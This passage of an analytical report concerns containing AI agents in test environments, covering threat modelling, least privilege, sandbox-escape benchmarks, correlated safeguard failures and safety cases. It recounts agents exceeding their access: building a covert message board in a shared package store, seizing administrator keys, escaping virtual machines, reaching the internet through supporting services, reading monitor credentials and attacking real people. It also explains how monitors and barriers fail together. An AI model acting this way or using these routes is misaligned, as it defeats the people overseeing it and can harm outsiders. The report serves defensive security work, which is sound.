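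Professionals might do better than students, though the students had more training than Microsoft's practitioners typically received. The more important limitation is that the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in STRIDE's catalogue, so every threat the students overlooked was one that somebody had already described. The study does not estimate how many threats the catalogue lacked, and a threat that nobody has described would count as neither found nor overlooked.

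Analysts also exclude threats deliberately by making assumptions. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024) describes research on 96 threat models of the same system. The researchers found 640 written assumptions, most often used to exclude threats. This is often sensible, because nobody can examine everything. But an analyst might write "separate runs can't communicate" beside the package store, which would remove the message board from the analysis before anyone had tested the assumption.

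### Language models as threat modellers

A language model can work through a long catalogue without fatigue, so it may miss fewer known threats. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, compared a tool they had built on OpenAI's GPT-5 with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which is based on STRIDE. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately vulnerable applications, which had 70 known vulnerabilities between them. An expert then checked whether each vulnerability matched at least one threat on each tool's list. In its best configuration, the GPT-5 tool covered 65 vulnerabilities (93%), and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%).

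Most of the difference came from the larger application, a simulated bank. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support, while the best versions of the GPT-5 tool found them all. This suggests that a fixed catalogue goes out of date when designers add a new kind of component.

The comparison favours the GPT-5 tool in some ways. Its best result on the bank combined two configurations. The researchers also did not count false positives, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. GPT-5 might have seen the applications during training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. Finally, the test counts only vulnerabilities that somebody has already described, so it can't show whether a language model would think of a new class of attack.

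Other tests were less favourable. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had eight language models sort threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories, using 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. The models only had to classify threats, which is a narrower task than finding them.

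*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* addresses missing threats more directly. The researchers gave three models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models also proposed some plausible threats that weren't on the reference list. So a language model can extend a human-written list, though these older models lacked the depth and reliability of experts. A plausible new threat may turn out to be impossible or harmless, so somebody has to check it.

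### Threat models for AI test environments

Some researchers write threat models for AI test environments and treat the AI under test as a possible attacker. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) argues that the test environment is itself part of the security boundary. It recommends that, before a run, developers state the run's scope, list the agent's tools, its credentials and every route for outgoing traffic, and test those routes. They should also decide who can pause the run and who must notify others. If OpenAI had followed this advice, it would have listed the shared credentials. But the advice concentrates on ways out of the environment, so a developer could follow it and still not check whether runs can reach one another.

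*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a more general threat model with ten classes of threat. For each class, it lists who might attack, by what path and across which boundary, what the attacker would affect, which controls apply, and the residual risk after those controls. For an outside attacker on the test infrastructure, for example, the controls include penetration tests and reviews of access rights, and the residual risk is "unknown vulnerabilities". For attacks on sensors, the residual risk is "novel physical channels".

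The class closest to the message board covers an attacker who uses shared hardware, storage or networks to reach other users of the same system. It would apply if the developer treated each run as a separate user. But Singh and colleagues describe a data leak or an intrusion, not two runs that cooperate.

Listing a residual risk such as "unknown vulnerabilities" reminds readers that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't indicate how many vulnerabilities there are. Singh and colleagues also rate a safety claim no higher than the weakest evidence it depends on. Suppose an agent performs well with simulated accounts, and the developer keeps complete records of every run. If the developer has no evidence that permission limits would hold on real accounts, support for the claim that the agent is safe on real accounts still counts as "absent". The rule prevents strong evidence on one point from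 hiding a gap on another, but only if somebody has recognised that the claim depends on the missing evidence.

### Estimating how much a search has missed

Statisticians have a way to estimate how often a search will turn up something new. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses, has made n findings and sorted them into classes. If n₁ of the classes contain exactly one finding, then

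P(next finding belongs to a new class) ≈ n₁ / n

If 8 of 40 findings are the only ones in their class, the estimated chance that the next finding will belong to a new class is 8/40, or 20%. If we set aside one of the 40 at random, the chance that its class does not appear among the other 39 is exactly 8 in 40. The next finding should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same process.

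The estimate covers how often new classes will appear, but not how many remain or how much harm they could do. A 20% chance of a new class could come from one common class that the team happened to miss, or from 200 classes with a chance of 0.1% each.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers define a class. It is 0% if they put all 40 findings in a single class, such as "the agent reached something it shouldn't", and 100% if they treat each finding as its own class.

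A narrow search makes the estimate too low. Suppose the red team looks only for routes to the internet and finds four classes of route ten times each. No class was found only once, so the estimate is zero, even though nobody has looked for messages between runs. Repeated attacks also make the estimate too low. If automated agents add 960 findings by repeating familiar attacks, and the 8 classes found only once are not found again, the estimate falls from 20% to 0.8%. Agents that copy one another's methods through a message board would produce many such repeats.

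The rule stops working when the system or the attacker changes in response to what has happened. If the developer blocks every class of escape that the red team found, the next escape must belong to a new class. OpenAI's agents got out again in July through a flaw that the company had not fixed. A more capable model may also find classes that its predecessors could not have found, and these cannot be predicted from a count of what those predecessors found.

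The test by Adamov and colleagues shows how a related estimate can go wrong even when nobody adapts. Two configurations of the GPT-5 tool found 54 and 52 of the bank's vulnerabilities, and the merged list contained 58. If merging simply pooled the two lists, they had 48 vulnerabilities in common. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about

54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5

so the 58 vulnerabilities found would be nearly all of them. But the bank had 63 known vulnerabilities, and the tool had missed five. Both searches used the same model on much of the same information, so they probably tended to miss the same things. A developer who compares several threat models from one language model could easily be too confident for the same reason. Comparing lists from different models, or from a model and a person, should help, provided that they don't share the same blind spots.

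### Red-team agents that search for missing threats

Developers can also use AI agents to look for threats missing from the list. OpenAI is expanding automated tests in which its own models search research environments for weaknesses, and it plans to make this red-teaming continuous. It recommends that organisations choose security properties that must always hold and have agents keep trying to break them. An agent told to break the rule "no run can reach the internet" can try any method it finds, so the developer doesn't have to list methods in advance.

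Repeating the tests is important because the environment changes. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. A threat model written in January may not describe the system running in June, and an agent that tests the real system every day could detect the difference before anyone updates the threat model.

Somebody still has to choose which properties the red-team agents try to violate. Agents that try only to reach the internet might use a message board along the way without reporting it as a problem. A developer can reduce this risk by also asking them to report any unexpected way of affecting another run, or by having people read samples of their work. If the agents find nothing, the result applies only to agents of similar ability that search for a similar time. The red-team agents also need containment, since their task is to find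 ways out.

People can also find missing threats by watching ordinary runs and adding what they see to the threat model. After OpenAI's internal team saw the message board in May, a revised threat model could have listed communication between runs as a threat, with separate credentials and tighter limits on writing as safeguards. OpenAI did not remove the shared credential from new runs until 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over the store.

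## Least privilege and isolation: removing routes instead of watching them

A developer can stop attacks that are missing from its threat model by withholding the access those attacks would need. If an agent's machine has no connection to the internet, the agent can't send anything there, even with a stolen password, a known exploit or a technique that nobody has described. The developer doesn't have to predict the method, and nobody has to read an alert in time. But this protection depends on the mechanism that blocks access, and OpenAI's failed in July 2026.

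### Principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic reasons for designing systems this way. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, describes security as a negative requirement. A secure system must prevent every unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, its designer would have to show that every possible threat had been anticipated. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious.

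Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the access its job requires. If an agent's account can only read packages, anyone who takes over the account can do only that, however they got in. If something goes wrong elsewhere, investigators also have fewer accounts to check.

A related principle is to refuse access unless a rule grants it, because people then notice mistakes sooner. If an engineer forgets to add a package site to the list of permitted addresses, downloads fail and someone soon complains. If the system instead permits every address not on a forbidden list, a forgotten entry leaves a route open, and nobody notices because ordinary work continues. Irregular's tests had this weakness. They kept running without the intended isolation guards, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for months.

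Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise what users share, because every shared mechanism could carry information between them. They were thinking of people sharing a computer, but the warning applies equally to agents sharing a package store.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" considered recording break-ins as an alternative to preventing them, and noted that few computer systems relied on it. A thief who forces a filing cabinet leaves visible damage, but an intruder in a computer can repair the damage and alter the record. Keeping the record on a separate machine reduces this problem, but even a perfect record doesn't undo a theft.

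### A credential for each run

OpenAI deliberately gave many of its research workloads the same credential for the package store so that agents could install software. The credential also let agents write to the store, and they used that access to build the message board without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents combined the shared credential with an unknown flaw in the store to obtain an administrator's credentials. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to respond, because cancelling it for one suspicious run cuts off all the others.

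A developer can instead give each run its own credential, limited to reading packages and valid only until the run ends. An agent that copies a credential from another run has little time to use it, and staff can cancel the credential without disturbing other work.

The developer still has to trust the software that issues and checks credentials. An agent with a narrow credential of its own might have exploited the same flaw in June. Expiry dates also don't protect against an agent that can issue new credentials. OpenAI's agents extracted the secret key the store used to sign its credentials, and on 19 July agents in a separate test found that key among files earlier agents left behind. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

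### No outbound network, and no indirect one

The agents in OpenAI's hacking tests had no direct internet connection. OpenAI provided the package store so they could still install software, and some workloads could also view outside pages through a web cache, a service that fetches pages under central rules. OpenAI describes these arrangements as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

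But an agent that can reach a service can indirectly reach whatever that service can. The rule against direct connections therefore protects the outside world only if nobody can misuse the service. In May and again in July, agents made the store contact outside addresses for them, and the store became their main route to the internet even though it was meant to limit their access.

A developer who denies outbound traffic by default therefore also has to apply the rule to supporting services. The developer could load the store with a chosen set of packages before the test and then cut its outbound connection. This removes the indirect route but limits agents to those packages.

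The developer still has to trust the equipment that enforces the rule and the people who configure it. Agents also must not be able to change the rule. On 19 July, after taking over part of OpenAI's cloud systems, agents created new public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet.

Removing access can also give agents a reason to look for a way out. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive, which it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After searching for a solution for a long time, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store. OpenAI later found that the models involved in the July breach had increasingly learned during training to probe their surroundings, particularly when tools or internet access they expected were missing.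 A developer that removes a connection should therefore either supply the files that tasks need or remove the tasks that depend on that connection.

### Shared services that agents can only read

A read-only package store makes it harder for agents to leave notes and stops them from tampering with what other machines download. One of OpenAI's agents replaced a program image in the store with its own version, so that its assigned practice target would run it and let the agent complete its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement.

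The store's software still has to enforce read-only access, and an agent that becomes an administrator can give itself permission to write. A store that fetches missing packages on request also isn't strictly read-only, because a request can change what it holds. Filling the store in advance fixes this and also closes the indirect route to the internet. Giving each run its own copy would go further, because agents would no longer share a store, but it would take more storage and maintenance.

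### Containers and virtual machines

Developers usually run an agent's code in a container or a virtual machine. These differ mainly in their use of the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and what each program may do. A container hides the machine's other programs and files from the agent, but the agent's code still uses the machine's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the agent out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An agent that takes over this inner kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

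*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how well language models break out of containers. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers added on purpose. Eight of the weaknesses are in the software that runs containers or in its settings, six are in the kernel, and four are in systems that manage groups of containers. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, and a model succeeded if it retrieved the contents of a file stored in the virtual machine but outside the container. The researchers told the model that it had to escape but not which weakness was present, and nobody monitored it.

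The researchers ran each model five times on each task and grouped the tasks by how hard a security professional would find them.

| Difficulty | Typical weakness | Result for the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Excessive permissions and exposed controls | High success rates |
| 3 | Known software flaws, or escapes that need several steps | 40% for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 4–5 | The hardest software and kernel flaws | No successes |

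The 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from 26% to 56%. Across all tasks, Opus succeeded in 49% of attempts, Anthropic's smaller Haiku model in 18%, and the openly available GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

The failures at the hardest levels did not last. The researchers tested several newer models released within two months of the paper's publication, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, scored too well for the benchmark to measure its limits. The newer models could also use 40 times as much text per attempt, so greater ability may not explain all of the improvement.

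Every weakness was known and deliberately added, so these results don't indicate how often a model would escape from an up-to-date, correctly configured container. The benchmark also excludes unknown flaws and escapes through the hypervisor. It shows most clearly that a configuration mistake that might remain on a developer's machine for months lets a capable agent escape easily.

The benchmark's development is more relevant to unknown routes. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AISI, designed the outer virtual machine to have no known vulnerabilities, but they found four unintended ways out, including two that relied on default login details they had left on the machine. They closed these routes and now look for others by reading transcripts of the agents' successful escapes.

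The preprint *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. One test counted how many of 14 system features associated with past attacks a sandboxed program could reach.

| Product | Method of isolation | Features reachable, out of 14 | Age of the isolation software in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | A program that stands in for the kernel | 5 | Continuously updated |
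| E2B | Virtual machine | 7 | Unchanged for 399 days, if customers host it themselves |
| Microsandbox | Lightweight virtual machine | 11 | Updated every one to three months |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | Included recent fixes in the standard installation |
| Arrakis | Virtual machine | 12 | Unchanged since February 2025 |

One of the virtual machines exposed more of these features than the container did. That doesn't make the container safer, because code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it. Code in the container also uses the host's kernel, so a newly published kernel flaw may apply there immediately. Still, the result suggests that advice to use a virtual machine is incomplete.

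The age of the software may matter just as much. When researchers reported flaws privately in advance, the makers of the isolation software generally released a fix on the day the flaw became public. Some products built on it then took more than 471 days to adopt the fixed version. During that time, an agent would need only a published exploit to escape.

Nobody had published a vulnerability in the software Microsandbox depends on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against treating this as a sign of safety, because nobody had studied that software closely or tested it continuously with automatically generated inputs. They decline to rank the products overall, since the best choice depends on which attacks an operator fears most.

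OpenAI's agents got out of more than one layer of this kind. On 9 July, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI does not report that either broke through the hypervisor, and the second didn't need to, because it reached the internet through the package store. On 19 July, agents used the known Linux flaw to get out of one of the store's own containers and take over the machine beneath it. A stronger virtual machine would not have closed the route through the store, and the machine beneath the container would still have been exposed even with stricter network rules.

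### Physical disconnection

The most thorough control is to have no network connection, which would be possible if engineers travelled to the data centre, as Jessica Ji proposes. Disconnection removes every route over the outside network, including those that depend on undiscovered flaws. It also means there is no firewall to misconfigure and no package store that can fetch pages from outside.

The servers that run the model have to be disconnected from the internet too, because they send the agent's commands to the sandbox. If they stay online, their connection to the sandbox is another route to protect. Runs inside the enclosure may still share a package store or a processor, so disconnecting them from the internet doesn't isolate them from one another.

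People then have to carry software in and results out. If an agent writes a program during the test and an engineer later runs it on a connected computer, the agent has affected the outside world without crossing a network. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a completely isolated system as one in which no information or control can flow between compartments. A test can't meet that definition, because its purpose is to produce information for people outside.

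### OpenAI's changes after the breach

On 20 July, OpenAI began by removing access. It required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all of them outbound network access. It deleted the private links between that environment and the web cache. It blocked access to the package store and later removed the store from the environment.

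In August, OpenAI described a more permanent design, which assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine, possibly through an unknown flaw. High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, but they can use a service that holds saved copies of web content if a specific task requires it. Other research workloads can be allowed to fetch live pages through that service only on a case-by-case basis.

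High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, with network restrictions at the sandbox and across the wider group of machines. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, as agents did on 19 July. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

These changes address the main mistake of July, which was to assume that an agent without a direct connection had no internet access, but they don't remove every shared service. On 26 May, agents that could reach the internet through the old web cache found other people's Hugging Face credentials online, and one agent used them to set up an application that could relay its web traffic. The new service needs tighter limits than the old cache had, and OpenAI has not published tests of how well those limits work. An agent got past a network filter in September, although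 OpenAI may not have finished the new design by then.

### Unknown flaws in the barriers

The argument that monitoring can't contain an agent because its designers can't anticipate everything also applies, with few changes, to barriers such as firewalls. A capable agent can find a flaw in a barrier's software or settings that nobody knew about, and if containment depends on that barrier, it fails. This happened to OpenAI on 8 July. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially those that seem logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence.

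Scale makes the problem worse. Suppose that each run has only a 0.1% chance of finding a way through a barrier, and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,200 runs succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. If the successful agent can post its method where others will find it, the rest no longer have to discover the flaw for themselves. A barrier that survives a hundred trial runs may therefore still fail in a large test.

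Barriers nevertheless have an advantage against unknown attacks. A monitor that works exactly as designed can still miss an attack that meets none of its conditions, whereas an agent has to find a flaw in a barrier to get past it, provided the barrier covers the route the agent takes. Designers can make that harder by keeping the barrier small enough to inspect line by line, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, since unwanted routes don't show up in normal use. Removing a route completely leaves no mechanism on it to attack, so filling the package store in advance is safer than letting it fetch approved packages through a filter, even if the filter has no known flaws.

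A barrier that someone forgot to switch on can look the same as one that works. Irregular told CNBC that its incidents "did not involve a sandbox escape", according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Experts told CNBC that monitoring could have detected the open internet connection in time for someone to stop the tests. A simpler check would probably also have exposed Irregular's missing guards. Before each run, a program inside the sandbox could try to contact an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This check would not have revealed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's store.

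### Tests that need the internet

The strictest isolation may make a test less informative. Bloomberg reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and AISI are among those who argue that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. A real attacker can read documentation, download tools and look up published exploits. If a test prevents a model from doing these things, the model may seem less dangerous than it is, and its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

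AISI gave its agents internet access in July for this reason, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a small number of runs, agents used that access against real people or systems, including the software maintainer who refused the malicious code. AISI had deliberately left this route open, so the agents had no barrier to break through. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, and it was ready to resume most of its work.

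Realism justifies live access for tests whose results depend on it, but it doesn't justify unrestricted access. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires, and most hacking tasks don't require writing to strangers. A developer can provide saved documentation, a fixed set of tools and practice targets on a closed network. If the agent needs something else, a person can fetch it or approve a single connection. This slows the test down, but it prevents the agent from using access granted for looking something up to contact strangers.

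Developers could also measure how much live access adds by running the same tasks with saved material and with a controlled connection, then comparing the scores. If the scores barely differed, the connection would not be worth its risk. Bloomberg cites no such measurement in support of the argument for internet access. Lahav has a commercial interest in the question because his company sells these tests, although AISI, a government body, has no such interest.

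Agents can sometimes recognize a saved copy of a website, as some of those that Trajectory Labs tested in October did. That may not matter much in a test of whether a model can break into a system, but it matters more in a test of whether the model would attack real people, because an agent that knows its target is fake may behave differently. Even then, the developer can use paid participants who have agreed to take part, and keep the connection closed to everyone else.

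## Defence in depth: when several safeguards fail together

Developers combine safeguards because any barrier may have an unknown flaw and every monitor misses some attacks. This approach, called defence in depth, is meant to prevent harm when one safeguard fails. It works well when the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. But a new kind of attack can defeat all of them for the same reason, so the combination may be much weaker than their separate failure rates suggest.

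### Multiplying failure rates

A developer can try to prevent an escape, detect it if prevention fails, and recover from whatever harm the agent does before it is stopped. Recovery can mean cancelling stolen credentials or rebuilding machines. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages.

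Suppose the barrier fails against 1% of attacks, the monitor misses 10%, and recovery fails 20% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 0.02%, or one attack in 5,000. But the exact rule is

P(all fail) = P(barrier fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the barrier failed) × P(recovery fails, given that both failed)

The ordinary failure rates can replace the conditional ones only if the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. Recovery and detection are not independent, because staff can't cancel a stolen password if they don't know about the theft. If recovery always fails when the monitor misses the attack, the result is 0.1%, five times higher.

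### Familiar and novel attacks

When an attack is novel, safeguards may not fail independently, even if they share no equipment or staff. Suppose a developer has three equally good safeguards, and 5% of attacks are novel.

| | Familiar attacks | Novel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attacks | 95% | 5% |
| Missed by any one layer | 5% | 80% |
| Missed by all three layers | 0.0125% | 51.2% |

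The last row assumes that the layers fail independently within each kind of attack. Over all attacks, each layer misses

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 8.75%

A developer who knows only this figure might multiply it by itself and expect all three layers to fail against 0.0875³, or about 0.07%, of attacks. The true rate is

0.95 × 0.05³ + 0.05 × 0.80³ ≈ 2.6%

This is about 38 times higher, and nearly all the attacks that get through are novel. The chance that an attack is novel rises from 5% to 46% after one layer misses it, and to 93% after two layers do. The third layer therefore faces mostly novel attacks and misses about 75% of what reaches it.

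Three layers still let through fewer attacks than one, 2.6% instead of 8.75%. But a fourth layer like the others would reduce the rate only to about 2%. The real rate could also be higher than in this example, because some novel attacks are probably harder to detect than others, and the layers would then tend to miss the same ones.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and accepts the majority's answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the idea to the success of spare hardware. Physical parts wear out at different times, so a spare will probably still work when the original fails. A second program helps only if it fails on different inputs from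 the first.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs.

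Of the 27 versions, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, though only for the program they had studied.

In a 1990 paper with Susan Brilliant, they examined the mistakes in more detail. Some programmers had made equivalent errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. More surprisingly, some apparently different errors in completely different algorithms caused failures on the same inputs. So a developer can't establish that two safeguards are independent just by checking that they use different code.

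Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students argued that versions could fail independently if teams followed best practice. Knight and Leveson replied that this claim needed experimental proof. Les Hatton later used Knight and Leveson's data to argue that several versions would still usually be more reliable than one, although other researchers disputed an assumption in his analysis.

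Settling the question for a particular system can take a lot of testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when software must be extremely reliable. Even confirming the 0.07% figure in the three-layer example at 95% confidence would take about 4,500 attacks without a total failure. The choice of attacks also matters. If all 4,500 were familiar, there would be a 57% chance that none got through, and the developer would wrongly conclude that multiplying the layers' failure rates had given an accurate estimate.

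Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the approach again. Versions from one model may share mistakes, so many of them could provide less protection than a few from different sources.

### Shared difficulty and deliberate differences

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input, and μ the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

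P(both fail) = μ² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be if the layers' miss rates could simply be multiplied. For two layers in the example above, μ² is 0.77% and the variance adds 2.67%, so about 3.4% of attacks get past both layers.

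In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions written by deliberately different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = μ_A × μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than the product of the two methods' failure rates.

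A safeguard can therefore be valuable even if it performs poorly on its own. Suppose the developer replaces one of the three layers with an allowlist that misses 20% of both familiar and novel attacks, because those attacks use a permitted address. The allowlist misses more attacks overall than the layer it replaces, which missed 8.75%. But it catches far more of the novel attacks, so the share of attacks that get past all three layers falls from 2.6% to about 0.7%.

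To choose such a combination, a developer has to record which attacks each safeguard misses, because separate detection rates don't show how much the misses overlap. An anomaly detector may add little to a set of signatures if both examine the same network traffic and the attack looks ordinary there. Making the package store read-only blocks some of those attacks, no matter how ordinary their traffic looks.

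### Several monitors in a row

A system with many monitors may still depend on one of them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a four-layer monitoring system that OpenAI published in October 2026. The first layer looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, the second uses an AI model to review the agent's reasoning and actions, and the third uses an investigating agent to examine what the reviewer flags.

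A later layer can't catch an attack the first layer missed if it receives only what the first layer flagged. Three monitors that each catch 90% of attacks and fail independently will together catch 99.9% if any one of them can raise the alarm, but only 73% if all three must flag the attack.

OpenAI partly addresses this by further reviewing a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer. A single missed action has only a 5% chance of being reviewed, but an agent that repeats it 59 times has a 95% chance of being reviewed at least once. The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal coding work skip the first layer and go straight to the AI reviewer, so the reviewer's misses matter most for them.

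### Common causes of failure in AI tests

Safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. If c is the chance that a shared cause defeats every layer, and q the chance that they all fail without it, then

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × q

If three independent layers each miss 5% of attacks, all three will miss the same attack 0.0125% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that an agent obtains a credential that opens all three, the combined failure rate rises to about 1%, roughly 80 times higher. The developer could then gain more by requiring a separate credential for each layer than by improving any one of them.

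OpenAI's package store was a shared cause of failure. Agents that controlled it could get around the network barrier and keep stolen keys for later runs.

A configuration error can have the same effect. Two firewalls provide little more protection than one if both load the same faulty list of permitted addresses. If a developer builds every test from one template, a guard missing from the template will be missing from all of them.

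On 20 September, an agent got past OpenAI's network controls because the company had misconfigured DNS. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is hard to reconcile with earlier reports that the run was outside OpenAI's monitoring by mistake. If the later account is right, monitoring worked as a second layer after the network controls failed, perhaps because it didn't depend on the DNS setting.

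A monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, and the agent can estimate the monitor's response by considering how it would respond itself. Using a different developer's model should reduce the overlap, but the two models may have learned from much of the same data.

An agent that can reach its monitor can defeat the barrier and the monitor in one attack. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A developer can keep such credentials on a separate system and raise an alert when a sensor stops reporting. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has also proposed storing records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them.

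People can also be a common cause of failure. If the same team reads every monitor's alerts and believes port scans are normal in hacking tests, a second monitor's alert about a scan probably won't change the team's decision.

### OpenAI's call for independent controls

After the July breach, OpenAI called for several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. It argued that agents would then have to "simultaneously circumvent" all of them.

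Multiplying the chances of passing each safeguard overstates the protection, because an agent can often get past one control and keep its position while it works on the next. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of three barriers on any attempt. It will need a million attempts on average if it has to pass all three in one attempt, but only about 300 if it can stay behind each barrier it has passed. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents took over its virtual machine and later got past the network controls. Detection between the barriers is valuable because it can send the agent back to the start.

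Controls that are built independently may not fail independently. Giving two controls separate software, credentials and administrators removes many common causes of failure, but both may still miss the same novel attack, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

OpenAI has separated some of its controls in the engineering sense. One control can cut off a research run's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if the run's own shutdown mechanism fails. OpenAI is also adding decoys and automatic probes that regularly test whether controls work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that companies should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and controls on the surrounding system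 as models gain wider access.

### Safety cases and attacks missing from them

A developer that relies on several safeguards needs to explain why they are sufficient together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

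On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

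Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work. The case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee looks for gaps in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new software flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

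That last rule would have been useful before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, and the July breach happened during tests of a model's abilities. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or deployment.

The harder problem is an attack that the case doesn't mention. According to Bu, the guidelines ask for monitors that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but worries about its "enumeration pattern" for residual risks, and doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His worry is reasonable because a list of remaining risks can look complete while omitting whatever nobody has thought of. OpenAI had already included "seeking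 out unknown-unknowns" in the first version of its framework for managing severe risks, but in 2026 its long-running model still failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

One way to account for such attacks is to give them their own term in the calculation:

P(all layers fail) = (1 − u) × k + u × v

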